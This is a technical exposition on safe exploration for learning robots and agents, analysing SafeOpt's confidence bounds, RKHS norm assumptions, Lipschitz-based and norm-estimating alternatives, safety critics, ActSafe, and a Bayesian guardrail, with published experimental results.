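SafeOpt relies on a graded score from each trial. The robot's steadiness falls noticeably before it tips, so a test at a safe setting helps show how close the danger is. A trip down Canal Street without a collision gives very little information about how close a collision was. To use SafeOpt for harms like collisions, the company would need to measure something that changes gradually as harm gets closer, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

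### Why the bound holds when the algorithm picks its own tests

SafeOpt's confidence bounds are the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$. Its safety depends on a guarantee of the form

$$\Pr\Big[\,|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The error in the estimate has two parts. The first comes from filling in the scores between tested settings, and would exist even with perfect measurements. A theorem limits it to a fixed multiple of $\sigma_t(x)$, regardless of which settings were tested or why. The second comes from measurement noise. SafeOpt picks the setting for each test before the result is measured, so if the noise averages zero given everything that came before, the choice of setting can't make the noise favorable on average.

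SafeOpt's estimates can still be biased, as the averages in the bandit trials were. The bound allows for this by limiting the accumulated noise at every step at once, whatever sequence of choices the algorithm makes. It also covers all settings at once, so it still holds for the setting that looks best, despite the winner's curse. Because the bound covers all steps together, the company's error rate doesn't grow with each night, as it would if each night's bound held only separately.

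The multiplier that achieves this is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

Here $R$ describes the size of the noise, whose extreme values must be no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The determinant grows with the number of tests, fastest when they are at unrelated settings. It accounts for the company's freedom to choose each test based on earlier results. The company accepts a probability of failure $\delta$, and $B$ is an assumed limit on the complexity of $f$.

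In practice, $B$ matters far more than the rest. Fiedler and colleagues compared algorithms on functions with a complexity of 10, using 20 tests, noise of at most 0.01, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$. With these values the second term can't exceed about 1.0, so $\beta_t$ lies between 10 and 11. Making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller would add only about 0.1. The failure probability covers only unlucky noise, not the chance that the engineer has set $B$ too low.

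### The limit on complexity

The measure of complexity is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that one can build from the kernel. Each building block is a bump with the shape of the kernel, centered on some point $x_i$ and scaled by a number $\alpha_i$. A function that is a sum of such bumps has the norm

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}$$

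A single bump of height 2 has a norm of 2. Sudden changes need much larger norms, because they require large positive and negative bumps that are close together and almost cancel out. If a function falls from 1 to −1 between two points whose kernel value is $k$, its norm is at least $\sqrt{2/(1-k)}$. With a length scale of 1, this lower bound is 1.5 for a fall over two units, 4.1 over half a unit and 20 over a tenth of a unit. Choosing $B$ therefore means assuming a limit on how suddenly the robot can lose its balance.

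Engineers may know the robot's weight and the friction of its wheels, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn such knowledge into a number for $B$ in realistic cases. Picking a huge value to be safe would make the bounds so wide that the algorithm could never certify anything new. Engineers can't find $B$ by trial and error either, because the algorithm has to be safe from its first test.

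### What happened when engineers guessed

Every implementation of SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues knew of had replaced the computed $\beta_t$ with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. To test this substitution, they generated 100 functions with norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function they created 10,000 data sets, each with 100 noisy measurements at random points between 0 and 1. On average, the function was more than two standard deviations from the estimate somewhere on the interval in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

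The results behind that average varied enormously between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The test was also demanding, because the data came from only a quarter of the interval. Far from any data, the shortcut's bounds are −2 and 2, whereas a function with norm 10 can reach 10. Bounds that fail lead to harm only if the algorithm relies on them where they fail, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with a correct limit on the slope. The table shows the results for SafeOpt and for LoSBO, their replacement for it. Performance is the margin above the threshold at the setting the algorithm would recommend, as a share of the largest possible margin.

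| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
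| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, the shortcut led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, compared with an average of 3.95% across functions. The worst case matters because a company with one robot faces one function and can't tell in advance whether it is a bad one. The average is also misleading when $B$ is a quarter of its true value. Fewer than 1% of runs then had an unsafe trial on average, but the rate for the worst function was more than 13 times the theorem's 1% limit for each function ($\delta = 0.01$).

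With the correct norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials, but nearly a third of the runs never expanded the initial safe region. The size of $\beta_t$ helps explain this. After one test with the values given earlier, the standard deviation at the tested setting is about 0.1. Multiplying it by a $\beta_t$ of just over 10 gives bounds about 1.0 on either side of the estimate, even though the measurement was accurate to 0.01. These bounds are correct but so cautious that they discard most of that accuracy, and the setting's lower bound may then be too low to certify any neighbor.

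Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of such algorithms when that safety depends on a bound on the norm. The approach is still widely used. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes confidence bounds as the most popular way to identify the safe set, and also cites a 2019 report of safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings. Other work relaxes different assumptions. For example, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives bounds for more general kinds of noise.

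### Using only a limit on the slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. Suppose the noise in any measurement is at most $E$. After measuring a score $y$ at setting $x$, the algorithm certifies every setting $x'$ for which

$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge h$$

The true score at $x$ is at least $y - E$, and it can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so every certified setting is safe. If the robot scores 0.9 at setting 5, with noise of at most 0.1 and a slope of at most 0.5, all settings within 1.6 units of 5 are safe. This guarantee has no failure probability. The Gaussian process still decides which certified setting to test next, but a poor choice only slows the search. Engineers can therefore adjust $\beta_t$ freely, even during a run.

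This also explains how LoSBO could outperform SafeOpt in the table. LoSBO used $\beta = 2$, the same shortcut that made SafeOpt unsafe, but only to choose among settings it had already certified. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases.

The table shows zero unsafe trials for LoSBO, which follows from the theorem because LoSBO received a valid slope limit. Fiedler and colleagues computed the steepest slope of each test function and added 10%, which an engineer can't do with a real robot. They argue that a slope limit is at least something engineers understand and can sometimes derive from physics or a detailed simulation. They also warn against estimating it from trials on the real system, because those trials would have to be safe too.

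### Estimating the norm from the log

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it from data. It generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far, within the noise, and computes the norm of each one. The average of these norms, plus a margin for the limited number of functions, sets a minimum for the estimate. A small neural network trained on artificial functions can raise the estimate above that minimum. In an example with a true norm of 1, the minimum was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

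Their theorem states that, with a chosen probability, the estimate is at least as large as the true norm, provided that the random functions' norms are on average at least as large as the true norm. They acknowledge that one can construct functions for which this assumption fails, especially functions with a very large norm and few measurements. The theorem covers only the norm estimate, and they leave a proof of safety to future work.

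*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives that proof for an improved algorithm. The algorithm sorts 1,000 random functions by norm, discards some of the largest and uses the largest norm that remains. With the paper's settings, it can discard almost 80. The proof gives 99% confidence that the random functions were a good enough draw. If they were, the probability that every trial in a run is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This guarantee would be too weak for a robot that shares the pavement with people, because it allows an unsafe trial in about one run out of nine.

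The algorithm did better than that in experiments, making no unsafe trials while it tuned control policies for six simulated systems, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. It improved all six. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often made unsafe trials, some of which crashed the lander. With a high guess, it mostly explored too little or stopped early. The new algorithm also tuned a real Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that balances a rod upright, in 30 trials without a failure.

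The proof assumes that the true function's norm and those of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the real system, so the engineer's way of generating random functions becomes a prior belief about it. The engineer has to guess what kinds of functions are likely instead of guessing a norm. In the version that the proof covers, the norm estimate can fall as data come in but never rise, even if later tests suggest a more complex function.

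### What safe data can't reveal

These methods learn only from trials that the algorithm considered safe, and the function may be much more complex elsewhere. Tokmak and colleagues expect large norms particularly in unsafe areas. In their example, a system's state is multiplied by a constant $a$ at each step. The state shrinks toward zero at $a = 0.9999$ but grows exponentially at $a = 1.0001$.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain why data alone can't settle the matter. Of all the functions that pass through a set of noise-free measurements, the one that a kernel method picks has the smallest norm. Its norm is therefore a lower limit on the true one, and finite data provide no upper limit without further assumptions. If $s$ is that smallest function, the true function satisfies

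$$\|f\|_k^2 = \|s\|_k^2 + \|f-s\|_k^2$$

The last term depends on how $f$ behaves away from the measurements, and it can be arbitrarily large. Their own method extrapolates from how the computed norm grows as measurements become denser. This requires evaluating the function safely and without noise, which an engineer might be able to do for a function inside a computer but not for a robot's steering.

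A large drop in safety can have almost no effect on the scores at settings already tested. Suppose the steadiness function has a pit 5 points deep, shaped like the kernel with a length scale of 1 and centered four units from the nearest tested setting. The pit lowers the score at that setting by $5e^{-8}$, or less than 0.002. With measurement noise of 0.01, the company would be unlikely to notice the pit, although the pit alone has a norm of 5.

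But the algorithm doesn't jump four units at once. One unit closer, the pit lowers the score by about 0.06, well above the noise, and two units closer, by 0.7. Tokmak and colleagues use a related argument for estimating norms locally, in small regions around the tested settings, because an algorithm that will never visit a distant region doesn't need an estimate of the function's complexity there. This reply works if the score drops detectably before it becomes dangerous. It is weaker for a pit much narrower than the kernel's length scale, which could begin between one tested setting and the next. The local regions also have to extend beyond the tested settings so that the algorithm can expand, and it has the least data in the new part of each region.

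The published tests don't resolve this objection. The 2025 paper tested its estimator on 200 random functions, and the estimate was too low for only two of them. But the measurements came from random points across the whole range, including the dangerous parts. A test of the objection would have to use only measurements from inside a safe set.

### When the robot has to keep moving

In SafeOpt, each test drive is a separate trial with a fresh start. On the street, an action may be harmless in itself but leave the robot going too fast to stop at the curb. Yang and colleagues require safety over the whole future. Their agent's uncertain model lists the possible next states for each state-action pair. A feasible zone is a set of these pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and every listed next state also has at least one action in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone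 can continue forever without an accident, as long as the model's lists always include the actual next state.

Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between finding a feasible zone and refining the model. It first finds the largest feasible zone under the current model, assuming the worst possible next state and the best available action at every step. The agent then explores this zone completely. For each state-action pair inside the zone, the algorithm replaces the list of possible next states with the one that occurred. For pairs outside, it removes next states that would require the environment to change faster than a Lipschitz constant $L$ allows. The shorter lists can make the zone larger in the next round.

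A short proof shows that expansion needs some such assumption. Suppose the agent already has the largest feasible zone its model permits. Any addition would then include an action with at least one listed outcome that leads out of the enlarged zone. The zone can therefore grow only if a new model removes a listed outcome for some action outside it. But all the agent's data come from inside the zone, so this can happen only if those data rule out outcomes of actions outside it.

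Yang and colleagues infer from this that the environment must be continuous, but strictly the argument requires only some connection between the two regions. A known physical law with one unknown constant, such as the robot's mass, would also work, because the agent could measure the constant inside the zone and apply it outside.

The lists never get longer and the zone never shrinks, so with a finite number of states and actions, the process must end. At that point, the zone is the largest that the model permits, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone permit. Yang and colleagues call this the equilibrium of safe exploration. The final zone can still be smaller than the truly safe one. Any safe actions left outside it are false alarms, which the agent can't correct by exploring without a stronger assumption.

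The algorithm never violated a constraint in tests on three small simulated tasks. In the first, a double integrator (an object that moves along a line and responds to pushes), the agent found the entire truly safe zone in 8 rounds. In the second, a pendulum, it found 52.05% of the zone before stopping after 14 rounds. In the third, a vehicle steering around an obstacle at constant speed, it found 95.78% in 10 rounds. The practical version goes through every combination of state and action, so it would be too slow for systems with many dimensions.

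The results depended heavily on $L$, whose correct value for the double integrator was 1.73. With $L$ set to 1.90, the agent still found the whole zone, in 10 rounds. With 2.00, an overestimate of 16%, exploration stopped almost immediately and the agent found only 1.08% of the zone. The agent also needed good initial knowledge. In the main experiment, it knew the true behavior in a small region around the resting point, and without that knowledge it found 0.04% of the zone.

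Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high $L$ and lowering it until the zone is large enough to be useful, but never going below the true value. An agent that doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop, because the zone keeps growing as $L$ falls, even after $L$ is too low. They also mention statistical methods that estimate $L$ from the steepest slopes in existing data, but data from safe operation may contain none of the steep slopes.

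### What the loop needs from its first model

The feedback loop in safe equilibrium exploration is harmless if every list in the first model includes the next state that will really occur and $L$ is at least as large as the true value. The algorithm then removes only outcomes that don't happen, so the real outcome stays on each list, and any zone that is safe for every listed outcome is safe in reality. The choice of data affects how fast the zone grows and where it stops, but it can't cause the algorithm to certify a dangerous action. The model's only errors are false alarms, and more data can remove them but not add new ones.

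The same holds for SafeOpt when $B$ and $L$ are large enough, apart from the small probability $\delta$. Yang and colleagues gave their simulated agents this advantage, because each initial list consisted of the states within a certain distance of the true next state. For real systems, Yang and colleagues propose letting physical quantities such as mass and friction vary over generous ranges, or fitting a Gaussian process or a set of neural networks to earlier data. The second option relies on the earlier data being representative.

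If the first model's list of possible outcomes leaves out the real one, the guarantee no longer applies. An action can then pass the worst-case check even though its real outcome is worse than anything on the list, and the robot discovers the error only by taking the action and having an accident. Yang and colleagues point out that a wrong model can still keep the robot safe if it is pessimistic enough, meaning that for every state and action, the worst outcome on the list is at least as dangerous as the real one. But an agent can't check this condition for actions it has never taken.

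An agent running SafeOpt can detect some errors in $L$ and $B$ from its log. If two scores differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their settings, after allowing for noise, then $L$ is too low. If the simplest function through a set of accurate measurements has a norm above $B$, then $B$ is too low. Finding no such contradictions is much weaker evidence that the bounds are right, as the pit example shows, because contradictions can appear only in the region the agent has already certified. SafeOpt also avoids the settings where a steep drop is most likely, which makes the log less informative about whether the bounds are too low.

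How far to trust the method therefore depends on where its limits come from. For the steering dial, an engineer could work out from the robot's width, weight and speed how quickly it can lose its balance, and defend the resulting slope limit to a safety inspector. Nobody has an equivalent limit for how much the collision risk can differ between two streets that look alike.

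## Safety critics: neural networks trained on the behavior they filter

SafeOpt and its successors certify settings or small simulated systems, and would be impractical for a robot that acts on camera images. Researchers who train neural networks by trial and error often use a safety critic instead, which is a neural network that predicts the harm that will follow from an action in a given state (the robot's current situation). The policy proposes an action, and the agent carries it out only if the critic's estimate is low enough. Otherwise, the agent draws another action from the policy or switches to a safer one.

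### Learning from later predictions

Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor predicted collisions over a short planned flight, so its log contained the right answer to each prediction. A delivery trip has hundreds of steps, and one collision at the end says little about which of them was the mistake. Most safety critics therefore use bootstrapping, which trains the estimate for one step on the critic's own estimate for the next. The training target for action $a$ in state $s$ is

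$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $c$ is 1 if the step ended in failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy would take there, and $Q$ is the critic. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives distant failures less weight.

Suppose Canal Street leads to a blind junction where 1 crossing in 10 ends in a collision. The critic has no data from the junction and estimates the risk there at 1 in 1,000. The robot has passed through the street's entrance, ten steps earlier, thousands of times without incident. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate at the entrance should be about 9%, but it settles at about 0.09% because it is based on the junction's estimate. More data from the entrance won't help, since every new training target contains the same error. Even after the robot has a collision at the junction, retraining has to correct the estimates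 step by step back to the entrance.

Discounting also makes the critic underestimate the risk of distant failures. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a perfectly trained critic would put the risk at 37% for a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps, and at 0.7% for one that is certain to happen in 500.

### How the filter shapes the data

The log contains only actions the agent carried out, so the critic trains on behavior it has already filtered. If the critic wrongly rates a safe junction as dangerous, bootstrapping also raises its danger estimates for the streets leading there, and the robot turns back earlier. One false alarm can then cut off data from a whole neighborhood through the hot stove effect. If the critic misses a danger, that error spreads backward in the same way until a collision corrects it.

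The critic's estimate also depends on the policy, because the policy chooses $a'$ in the target. The critic may rate fast driving toward a corner as safe because the current policy always brakes at the next step. If later training makes the policy brake less, the old estimate becomes wrong even though the corner is the same.

### Raising predicted failure on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried to make the critic err on the side of caution. They added a term to its training loss that pushes up the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and pushes down the estimates for actions in the log. If the critic stored a separate number for every state and action, the lowest loss would be at

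$$Q(s,a) = \bar{y} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\log}(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average bootstrapped target, $\pi$ is how often the policy chooses the action, $\pi_{\log}$ is how often the action appears in the log for that state, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

The paper uses $\alpha = 0.5$. If an action makes up 20% of the log and the policy chooses it 40% of the time, its estimate rises by 0.5. If the policy instead chooses it 10% of the time, its estimate falls by 0.25. The estimates are therefore too high when averaged over the policy's choices, but the estimate for a particular action can be too low.

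An action that the filter always rejects never enters the log, so no term in the loss keeps its estimated harm low. As long as the policy keeps proposing the action, training raises the estimate toward its maximum of 1. A false alarm can therefore grow without new evidence, although in a neural network, data on similar actions would limit the increase.

The agent samples 100 actions from its policy and carries out the one with the lowest estimate. That estimate is supposed to be below the threshold

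$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\left(\chi - \hat{V}\right)$$

where $\chi$ is the failure rate the designers will accept per episode and $\hat{V}$ is the rate in the previous round of training. With $\chi = 3\%$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a round in which 1% of episodes failed gives a threshold of 0.0002. If more than 3% failed, the threshold is negative and no probability can meet it. The agent then takes the lowest-rated action anyway. This is most likely to happen early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

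Picking the lowest of 100 estimates also tends to select one that is too low, an effect called the winner's curse. If all 100 actions were equally risky and the critic's errors were independent and normally distributed, the chosen estimate would be too low by 2.5 standard deviations on average. The errors for similar actions are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

### A bound that the settings make empty

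Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, and $\delta$ limits how far one update can move the policy. The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in failure probability in any state from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step.

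To keep failures below $\chi$, the overestimate $\Delta$ has to be larger than the fraction inside the brackets. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and the paper gives 2 as the best value of $\epsilon_C$ that one can guarantee in advance. With these values, the fraction is about 28. But $\Delta$ is an error in the difference between two probabilities, so it can't be more than 2, and the theorem doesn't rule out any failure rate with these settings. The true $\epsilon_C$ may be far smaller, but it depends on the real failure probabilities, which the agent is trying to learn.

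The proof also assumes that every action the agent carries out has passed the filter. But after 100 tries the agent acts even if none has passed, and the paper acknowledges that this breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still wrong.

The experimental results are better than the bound. In simulated tasks that included steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Failures still occurred with $\chi$ set to zero, mostly at the start. The failure rate generally fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Performance was nearly the same with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which suggests that the deliberate overestimate, whose strength $\alpha$ sets, was not the main reason for the improvement.

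### Concentrating caution where the critic is unsure

Raising estimates broadly can make safe and dangerous actions look alike, which gives the policy little guidance on how to become safer. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, propose the Uncertain Safety Critic, which adds more caution where the critic has less evidence. For each logged state and action, they compute the gradient $g$, which describes how the critic's output would respond to small changes in its parameters. The uncertainty score is

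$$u = g^{\top}\left(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top} + \delta I\right)^{-1} g$$

where the $g_i$ are the gradients for a batch of logged examples and $\delta$ is now a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score is high when an example depends on combinations of parameters that the rest of the batch does little to determine.

The weight on caution is $\ln(1+u)$, doubled if the action's predicted cost is above the batch average. With $u=3$, the weight is 2.8 for actions above that average and 1.4 for the rest. A dangerous action whose cost the critic underestimates may well get the smaller weight.

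The paper's printed loss raises the predicted cost of logged actions relative to random alternatives, the reverse of the term that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used. Either the sign is a misprint or the loss adds caution about actions that the agent has already tried.

After each update, a refinement step picks the logged examples the critic is most uncertain about. It interpolates cost targets for them from nearby examples that the critic predicts confidently, then trains the critic on those targets. This adds no observations. If those nearby examples are wrong, the step spreads their error while lowering the uncertainty score.

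The table shows average cost per episode on six simulated tasks.

| Task | Cost limit | No critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
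| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

The new critic had the lowest safety cost on three tasks, but its average cost was above the limit on four. Its advantage is clearer when rewards are included. On CarButton2, the plain critic's cost was low partly because the agent accomplished little, earning a reward of 2.48 compared with 7.69 with the new critic. The paper's headline figure of about 40% fewer violations matches the comparison with no critic on CarButton1. The conservative critic's costs were more than 20% higher than the plain critic's on three tasks, so overestimating harm during training didn't reliably reduce it. However, the results varied a lot within each task.

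Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions on CarGoal2 with the true map of hazards. The new critic's error in the slope of predicted cost was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the plain critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. The policy can use an accurate slope to choose which way to move, but an action rated at 1% may not cause harm 1% of the time.

### A critic that had seen only careful behavior

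Some systems train a separate safety policy, whose only goal is to avoid failure, and use its critic to filter the actions of a different policy that does the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) found that such a critic learns how far the safety policy can stay from failure, but learns little about the ordinary task actions it has to filter once the robot starts work. This is because the critic's training buffer holds actions from the safety policy, which might never grasp an object.

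In one experiment, a robot arm held an open bag of candy by its closed end and received commands for a diagonal lift that would spill the contents. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's behavior, the filtered robot moved erratically and spilled candy in 20% of trials. When half the training buffer was filled with the task policy's behavior instead, the robot moved more steadily, spilled candy less often, and slid the bag along the table rather than lifting it.

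Collecting that extra behavior spilled no candy because the critic trained inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The world model had learned from recorded trials, including failures that people had labeled. The critic can therefore be trusted only if the world model's predictions for task actions are right.

The study also found that yes-or-no failure labels tend to produce a critic that rates almost every action as equally safe until the last moment, which gives the filter no basis for choosing a small adjustment. SafeOpt avoids this by requiring a graded score. Nakamura and colleagues obtained a similar score from yes-or-no labels by penalizing overly abrupt changes in the network's output between safe and failed examples. In trials with a learned task policy, the unfiltered robot spilled candy 62% of the time. None of the filters allowed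 a spill, but one that switched to the safety policy whenever the critic rated an action unsafe completed only 38% of lifts, compared with 80% for the new method.

### How often a critic passes unsafe actions

A low accident rate doesn't show how often the critic is wrong, because misjudged actions don't always cause accidents. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures the critic's errors directly. Its method, FOCAL, generates 16 candidate actions at each step and takes the one with the highest predicted reward among those its critic rates as safe. If none is rated safe, it takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard.

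They recorded the critic's rating of every action the agent carried out, then checked whether a violation followed later in the episode.

| Task | Steps | Rated safe, among steps followed by a violation | Rated unsafe, among steps not followed by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | No violations | 20.3% |
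| AntVelocity | 20,000 | No violations | 9.2% |

On the three tasks with violations, the critic had approved between an eighth and a quarter of the actions that preceded them. These are the right actions to check because the agent chose them. The agent still met the benchmark's limit on average cost on all five tasks, so a company that looked only at average cost would have missed the problem.

False alarms were just as common. The DroneRun figures imply that the critic rejected all 16 candidates on nearly 40% of steps, and that only about a quarter of those steps came before a violation.

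However, Keswani and colleagues point out that these rates reflect both the critic's mistakes and what the policy did afterward. If the agent took a harmless action and then made a bad turn 50 steps later, the harmless action counts as unsafe. A dangerous action can also count as safe because later actions rescued the agent.

FOCAL also learns offline, from a fixed dataset that other policies collected, so its critic never trains on behavior it has filtered, and the errors in the table arose without that feedback loop. If the agent kept learning from its own actions, the log would include its violations, which could help the critic correct some missed dangers, but many of the false alarms would probably remain.

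Keswani and colleagues also tested the system on data containing little harm. They kept only the 20% of recorded runs with the lowest cost and retrained the system on three tasks. It committed no violations on any of them, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The remaining runs still included some violations, though, so the critic had examples of harm to learn from.

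### Seeking information under a worst-case model

The critics so far affect exploration only by restricting it. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, present an algorithm that deliberately looks for informative experience within a limit on harm. It learns a model of how the world responds to actions, and keeps the set $\mathcal{M}$ of all models that are still plausible given the data. The cost of each situation is known, so the uncertainty is about where actions lead. For a policy $\pi$, the pessimistic cost is

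$$P(\pi) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi,f)$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of an episode if model $f$ is true.

ActSafe starts from a few policies that are known to be safe and adds new ones that are similar enough to a policy already in the set. Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, a known policy has a pessimistic cost of 15, and a new policy's differences from it can add at most 8. The total is 23, so the new policy qualifies. Among the qualifying policies, the agent runs the one whose path goes through the most uncertain parts of the model. The results rule out some of the plausible models, which lowers the pessimistic costs, so more policies qualify. After a set number of episodes, the agent starts pursuing its actual task.

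As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The actual cost of an episode can still exceed the budget by chance. The theorem requires the starting policies to be safe, the world to respond smoothly to actions, and the model to be "well-calibrated" in the same strong sense that Yang and colleagues use. As and colleagues derive calibration from a Gaussian process and a bound on complexity, so an engineer again has to supply a number like SafeOpt's $B$.

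*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with one cautious policy, for example from a simulator or earlier data. It explores optimistically under a learned model and returns to the cautious policy when a pessimistic estimate of future harm gets too high. The fallback also depends on the model's uncertainty being right, because a policy that is safe from the depot may not be safe from wherever exploration has taken the robot. SOOPER's proofs, like ActSafe's, assume calibrated uncertainty, while the practical versions of both estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of neural networks like the one in Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor.

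### Is the ensemble right about its uncertainty?

In ActSafe's practical version, the set of plausible models is the ensemble of networks. The proof requires that set to include the true world, but a handful of networks will almost never include an exact model of it. Safety in practice depends on whether the ensemble's worst prediction is at least as bad as what really happens.

Even a very good ensemble would often fail this test. Suppose it has five networks, and the truth is statistically just like a sixth network's prediction. For a policy chosen in advance, the truth is then worse than all five predictions with probability 1/6. The agent makes this more likely by running only policies that the ensemble rates as acceptable. Real ensembles may do worse, because networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. An algorithm can compensate by penalizing disagreement more,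 but the penalty has no effect where the networks agree.

The evidence from As and colleagues for the ensemble is indirect. In simulated navigation from camera images, ActSafe exceeded its safety limits much less than earlier methods did. On three harder tasks where rewards were rare, it broke the limit only once. Accurate uncertainty estimates could explain these results, but so could general caution or good initial data. Every agent had a 200,000-step warm-up with no penalty for harm before the safety requirement began. According to As and colleagues, a network with random starting weights can't be safe without some prior knowledge.

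The role of pessimism is clearer in ActSafe's smaller tests with Gaussian processes, on tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Over ten episodes, ActSafe incurred no safety cost, while a version that planned with the average prediction did. This supports using uncertainty to restrict exploration, but it doesn't test the neural ensemble.

Two other results, though not about world models, give reasons to doubt that networks will disagree where data are missing. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their critic with an ensemble of 20 critics, which also got close to zero failures but took longer. In Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech experiment, disagreement inside a network often failed to flag the kinds of examples that the training data lacked.

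Existing methods for recalibrating a neural network's uncertainty, which As and colleagues mention, compare predictions with observed outcomes and widen the uncertainty range if too many outcomes fall outside it. These outcomes come from actions that someone has already tried, so a correction that works on Park Road may be too small for Canal Street.

A more direct test would record the ensemble's predicted worst-case cost for each new policy before the agent runs it, then compare it with the policy's average cost over several episodes. This would check the predictions at the edge of the agent's experience, where the safety argument depends on them most. It could reveal missed dangers, but only by letting the agent run into some of them. It would not detect false alarms among the policies the ensemble had ruled out.

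## The exploding bandit: a Bayesian guardrail on a learning agent

ActSafe's proof needs a set of plausible models that includes the true one, and a handful of neural networks isn't guaranteed to include it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show how a learner that can do exact Bayesian calculations could build a set that very probably includes the true model, even when an agent chose the data. They use the set as a guardrail, a rule that rejects a proposed action when its estimated harm exceeds a threshold.

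### The most worried member of the committee

A theory here is a complete account of how the data arise, including the probability of harm from any action in any situation. The learner's prior gives each theory $\tau$ a probability $P(\tau)$. After seeing data $D$, the learner computes the posterior,

$$P(\tau\mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}$$

where $P_\tau(D)$ is the probability that the theory gave to the data. Theories that predicted the data well gain probability at the expense of the others.

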